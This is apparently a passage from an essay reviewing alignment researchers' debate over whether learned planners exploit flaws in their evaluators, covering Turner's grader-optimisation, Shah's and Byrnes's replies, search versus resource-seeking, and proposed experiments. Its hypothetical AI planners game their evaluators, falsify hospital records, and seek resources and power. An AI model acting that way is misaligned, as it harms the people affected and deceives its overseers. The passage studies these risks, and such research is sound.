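Belrose and Pope's fourth premise connects the hospital classifier with learned search. They ask why an evaluator that emerged in training should give its highest scores to complex plans that work in very unfamiliar situations, when the inputs that score highest on deliberately trained classifiers look nothing like that.

One difference is that the hospital classifier was trained only on historical plans, which nobody had selected for fooling it. If a network already plans during training, its evaluator is trained on the plans its own search selects. Whenever the search finds a plan that scores well but fails, the network does badly and gradient descent adjusts its weights. This should remove the easiest ways to fool the evaluator, so that it rewards plans that work, at least on the training tasks.

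Wentworth similarly expects gradient descent, like evolution and learning within a lifetime, to push a planner's internal goal roughly into line with natural structures in the world. He agrees with Belrose and Pope that the goal needn't correspond neatly to anything in the environment, but a planner that aimed at real things would be more useful in training than one that aimed at a quirk of its own scoring.

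This hardening covers only the plans that the search reaches during training. If an operator later let the planner consider a hundred times as many candidates, it could reach plans unlike any its evaluator had been tested on, and some of the first new extremes might be useless again. Chess engines avoid this problem partly because, unlike any planner in the wider world, they can use the rules to predict the result of every move exactly, so their search can't exploit a mistake about where a piece will land.

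The argument from learned search therefore applies only if an imperfect evaluator has three properties: it scores predicted consequences, its predictions stay accurate for unusual plans, and its values leave out something people care about. The cauldron example assumed all three by listing each plan's correct consequences in a table. The hospital classifier lacks the first property, so it is a good counterexample to the claim that any powerful search with a simple objective is dangerous, but weak evidence about a planner that has all three.

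A catastrophe would also require that gaining resources or control raise the score. Falsified records could hurt many patients, but taking over the city would do little to raise the hospital system's score.

### Turner's two schoolboys

Turner offers a different reason to doubt that a capable agent would look for extremes of its evaluator. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school and can choose what he cares about. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard.

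The first boy benefits from any plan that his model of his mother would rate highly, including plans that exploit her blind spots. Turner calls this grader-optimisation, where an agent's main or only aim is a high output from some grading procedure. The agent doesn't have to tamper with anything physical. The grader could be imaginary, such as an Albert Einstein who rates the plan after thinking about it for a while.

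In Turner's example, the second boy arrives at school while his friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in maths class, which conflicts with his wish to learn. So he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts to walk away. He compares possible futures and picks the one that seems better, but he isn't trying to find the plan he would rate most highly. The rating helps him work hard, and he has no reason to look for plans whose ratings would be too high.

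Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun also uses a grader without being a grader-optimiser. Turner objects to agents whose goal is to get a high grade, and to agents that consider every possible plan and choose the one with the highest grade.

Part of his case is that a short list of plans limits the damage from a bad evaluator. He thinks he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions. In the earlier calculation with a mediocre evaluator, where value and error both follow standard bell curves, the highest-rated plan has an expected error of about 0.60 if it is chosen from three plans and 2.72 if it is chosen from 10,000.

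A reflective agent can also choose what to think about next, and its values guide that choice. An agent that values diamonds could predict that imagining a hostile superintelligence in great detail might get it tricked into a worthless plan. It would expect fewer diamonds from that line of thought, so it would spend the time looking for better ways to make them.

On this view, values don't need to be perfect. A person's liking for sweets might consist of thousands of small influences on their decisions, such as reaching for a sweet when they see one. Someone who lost a few of these would still like sweets. A grader that has to score every possible plan can't tolerate even a few errors, because one wildly overrated plan is enough to ruin the result. Turner thought it about 95% likely that developers won't train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90%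 likely even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent.

If Turner is right, his second kind of agent avoids the useless extremes. A planner that cared about actual lawsuits would realise that constant cleaning only looks good to a classifier. But it would have no reason to avoid falsifying the records, because that does prevent lawsuits. A model that values full cauldrons and gives no weight to spills can also flood the room while predicting the results correctly. Turner's distinction therefore helps much more with prediction error than with valuation error, and an agent that makes fewer prediction errors could be more dangerous if it still makes valuation errors. Turner accepts that the second boy would be deadly if he had bad values.

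### Where does the short list come from?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that considering only two or three plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe. The plans presumably aren't random, so their safety depends on the process that produced them. A capable agent's plans must result from strong selection for something, wherever in its thinking that selection happens.

Shah considered several ways in which the short list could be safe:

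- **The plans resemble ones that people or AIs have tried before.** He thought this would meaningfully improve safety for a while, but that people would eventually want very novel plans.
- **The plans come from some safe subset.** He asked what that subset is, and why anyone should expect the agent to stay inside it.
- **Good values choose the candidates.** This works if the agent has good values, but developers still have to instil them.
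- **The plans aren't strongly selected for anything.** Shah took this to mean that the system isn't very capable.

His example of a near miss is a boy who values difficult work, which is close to what his mother wanted. He enrols in harder and harder courses, and his grades keep falling. Shah also imagined trainers who reward an agent for producing pictures of diamonds because they mistake them for real diamonds. The agent might come to value the pictures. Another agent might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, make diamonds throughout its training, and later fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner's point about sweets doesn't cover these cases, because the agent's values are aimed at the wrong thing, not just missing a small part.

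Shah thought it was unclear whether grader-optimisers are better or worse than agents with fixed values, since a grader might be robust enough that its agent couldn't exploit it. A grader can also allow for uncertainty about what developers want. If they don't know whether they would prefer diamonds or sapphires, it can give its highest score to a plan that helps them decide. Giving an agent a fixed value for diamonds makes that choice in advance. Turner thought Shah was treating a nearly hopeless design and a merely difficult one as equally bad.

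Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who focuses on the algorithms of the brain, replied that whether a plan exploits an error depends on whose point of view you take. If a programmer wants an agent to value diamonds, but the agent's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the agent may find what it considers an excellent new way to make a lot of diamonds, while the programmer sees it as exploiting a loophole. So an agent that avoids fooling itself may still choose plans that its programmer would call adversarial. Byrnes thinks the conflict between agent and programmer seems to vanish in Turner's account only because the account leaves the programmer out.

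Byrnes also thought that Turner's objections applied only to simple graders that never change. A grader that compares a plan with a billion stored patterns and averages the results could lose a few patterns without much effect, just as a person could lose a few of the influences that make them like sweets. After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He said he objects to an agent whose main goal is the grader's output, not to every agent that contains a grader.

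Other participants questioned whether reflection is much protection even for an agent with good values. One imagined Turner's hard-working boy reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that his brain causes his distraction, and asking a friend to operate on it. Turner agreed that the boy could make such a mistake, but said the boy wouldn't be seeking one out. Wei Dai pointed out that people often fall for scams, cults and crazy ideologies, even though they too would rather not fool themselves. Turner answered that other people usually design those ideas to be persuasive. Dai thought that many come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. He added that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would run into dangerous ideas about as often.

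Dai's comparison is a good reason to doubt that reflection alone solves the problem. But most people who plan their week don't end up in a cult, so Turner seems right that an agent's errors depend heavily on how it searches, not only on how well it grades.

### Can search and resource-seeking come apart?

Belrose makes a broader claim that would weaken the worry about planners even if the extreme actions they found were competent. She suspects a "double dissociation" between search as a mechanism and "grabby consequentialism", her term for pursuing goals by acquiring resources and power. That is, she thinks mechanistic search is almost always benign, and that a system can be grabby without containing a search mechanism.

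The Sokoban network is a clear case of search without resource-seeking, because it develops rival routes and chooses between them but has nothing to acquire. The hospital planner would be another. A language model that has learned to imitate ambitious executives could show the opposite, resource-seeking without search. It might try to gain budget and influence because the people in its training data did, without comparing alternatives. This fits Belrose and Pope's view that a model picks up patterns of behaviour from its data, and that calling some of those patterns a goal is only a convenient description.

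Wentworth "definitely" agreed that resource-seeking doesn't require mechanistic search. He was more sceptical that general-purpose search is usually benign, though he would accept that claim for some weaker kind of search. So the two agree about the Sokoban network but disagree about general-purpose planners, which nobody has yet found inside a network.

Even a perfect double dissociation wouldn't show that search and resource-seeking are statistically independent. Most smokers never get lung cancer, and some people who have never smoked do, yet smoking greatly increases the risk. Search could likewise increase the risk of resource-seeking. A general planner that considers many actions is more likely to find that money or access would help with its task, whereas a system of habits must have learned this in training. Whether the planner then pursues money or access depends on its evaluator.

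If Belrose is right that imitation can produce resource-seeking without search, finding no planner in a network would not prove it safe. Developers would also have to check for resource-seeking learned by imitation.

### More recent arguments

In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Byrnes accepted that randomly chosen networks are very unlikely to be good at deception and long-term planning, and noted that even GPT-5 had some limitations in these areas. But he argued that this is irrelevant for people who worry about powerful AI, because they assume a powerful system already has those abilities.

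The same reasoning applies to the hospital planner. A hospital would stop using a system that assigned its surgeons to clean all day, and the developer would replace the evaluator with one that took more account of consequences. So the systems that stayed in use would be those whose extreme plans at least accomplished the task. A critic could answer that a system can become very capable without relying heavily on its evaluator. If a language model proposes excellent plans and the evaluator only removes the worst of them, better proposals would improve the system without pushing it towards extremes.

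Another participant in that discussion argued that, even after giving more weight to the solutions networks favour, far more of them generalise in unwanted ways than in wanted ones. Nobody in the exchange calculated either number. Someone who defended part of Belrose and Pope's case asked why this argument wouldn't also rule out what deep learning already does well. For example, language-model assistants follow new instructions, and can do so in other languages even when their instruction-following examples were in English. If evaluators generalise as well as this, their valuation errors may be small in familiar tasks. But success at following instructions doesn't show how an evaluator ranks plans that no person would propose.

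Elsewhere, Byrnes names three arguments for expecting a ruthless AI that cares only about consequences: "the external competition argument", "the internal competition argument" and "the training argument". He calls all three "directionally valid". Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less, so Byrnes and Belrose disagree about more than the hospital example.

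### What would each side expect to see?

These positions imply different results for several experiments, although the people who hold them haven't necessarily made these predictions themselves.

| Experiment | If extremes are mostly useless | If extremes can be competent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights fixed and search through many more plans | The chosen plans increasingly fail at the evaluator's own goal | They keep achieving that goal, at a growing cost to things it leaves out |
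| Improve the world model but leave the evaluator's values alone | The chosen plans still exploit quirks of the evaluator | They work more often, including the harmful ones |
| Find the inputs that an evaluator inside a network scores highest | They look like nonsense or exaggerated training examples | Some describe coherent plans |
| Compare networks with similar training data but different amounts of general-purpose search | The amount of search doesn't predict resource-seeking | More search goes with more resource-seeking when resources help |

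Researchers could test Turner's view separately by showing an agent a line of thought that would trick its own evaluator and seeing whether the agent follows it. Turner would expect a grader-optimiser to follow it and a reflective agent with direct values to avoid it. Shah and Byrnes could accept that result and still expect the reflective agent to choose plans its programmers would hate, so the researchers would also have to ask the programmers what they think of its plans.

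The first experiment in the table may be the easiest to run, but it needs two measurements. In Gao and colleagues' work, a second reward model stood in for human judgement, and its score fell when the search went too far. A useless answer and a competently harmful one would both lower that score. To tell them apart, researchers would have to carry out the chosen plans in a simulation and score each outcome by the planner's own standard and by people's. If both scores fell as the search grew, Belrose and Pope would be right about that planner, but if people's score fell while the planner's own stayed high, its extremes would be competent.
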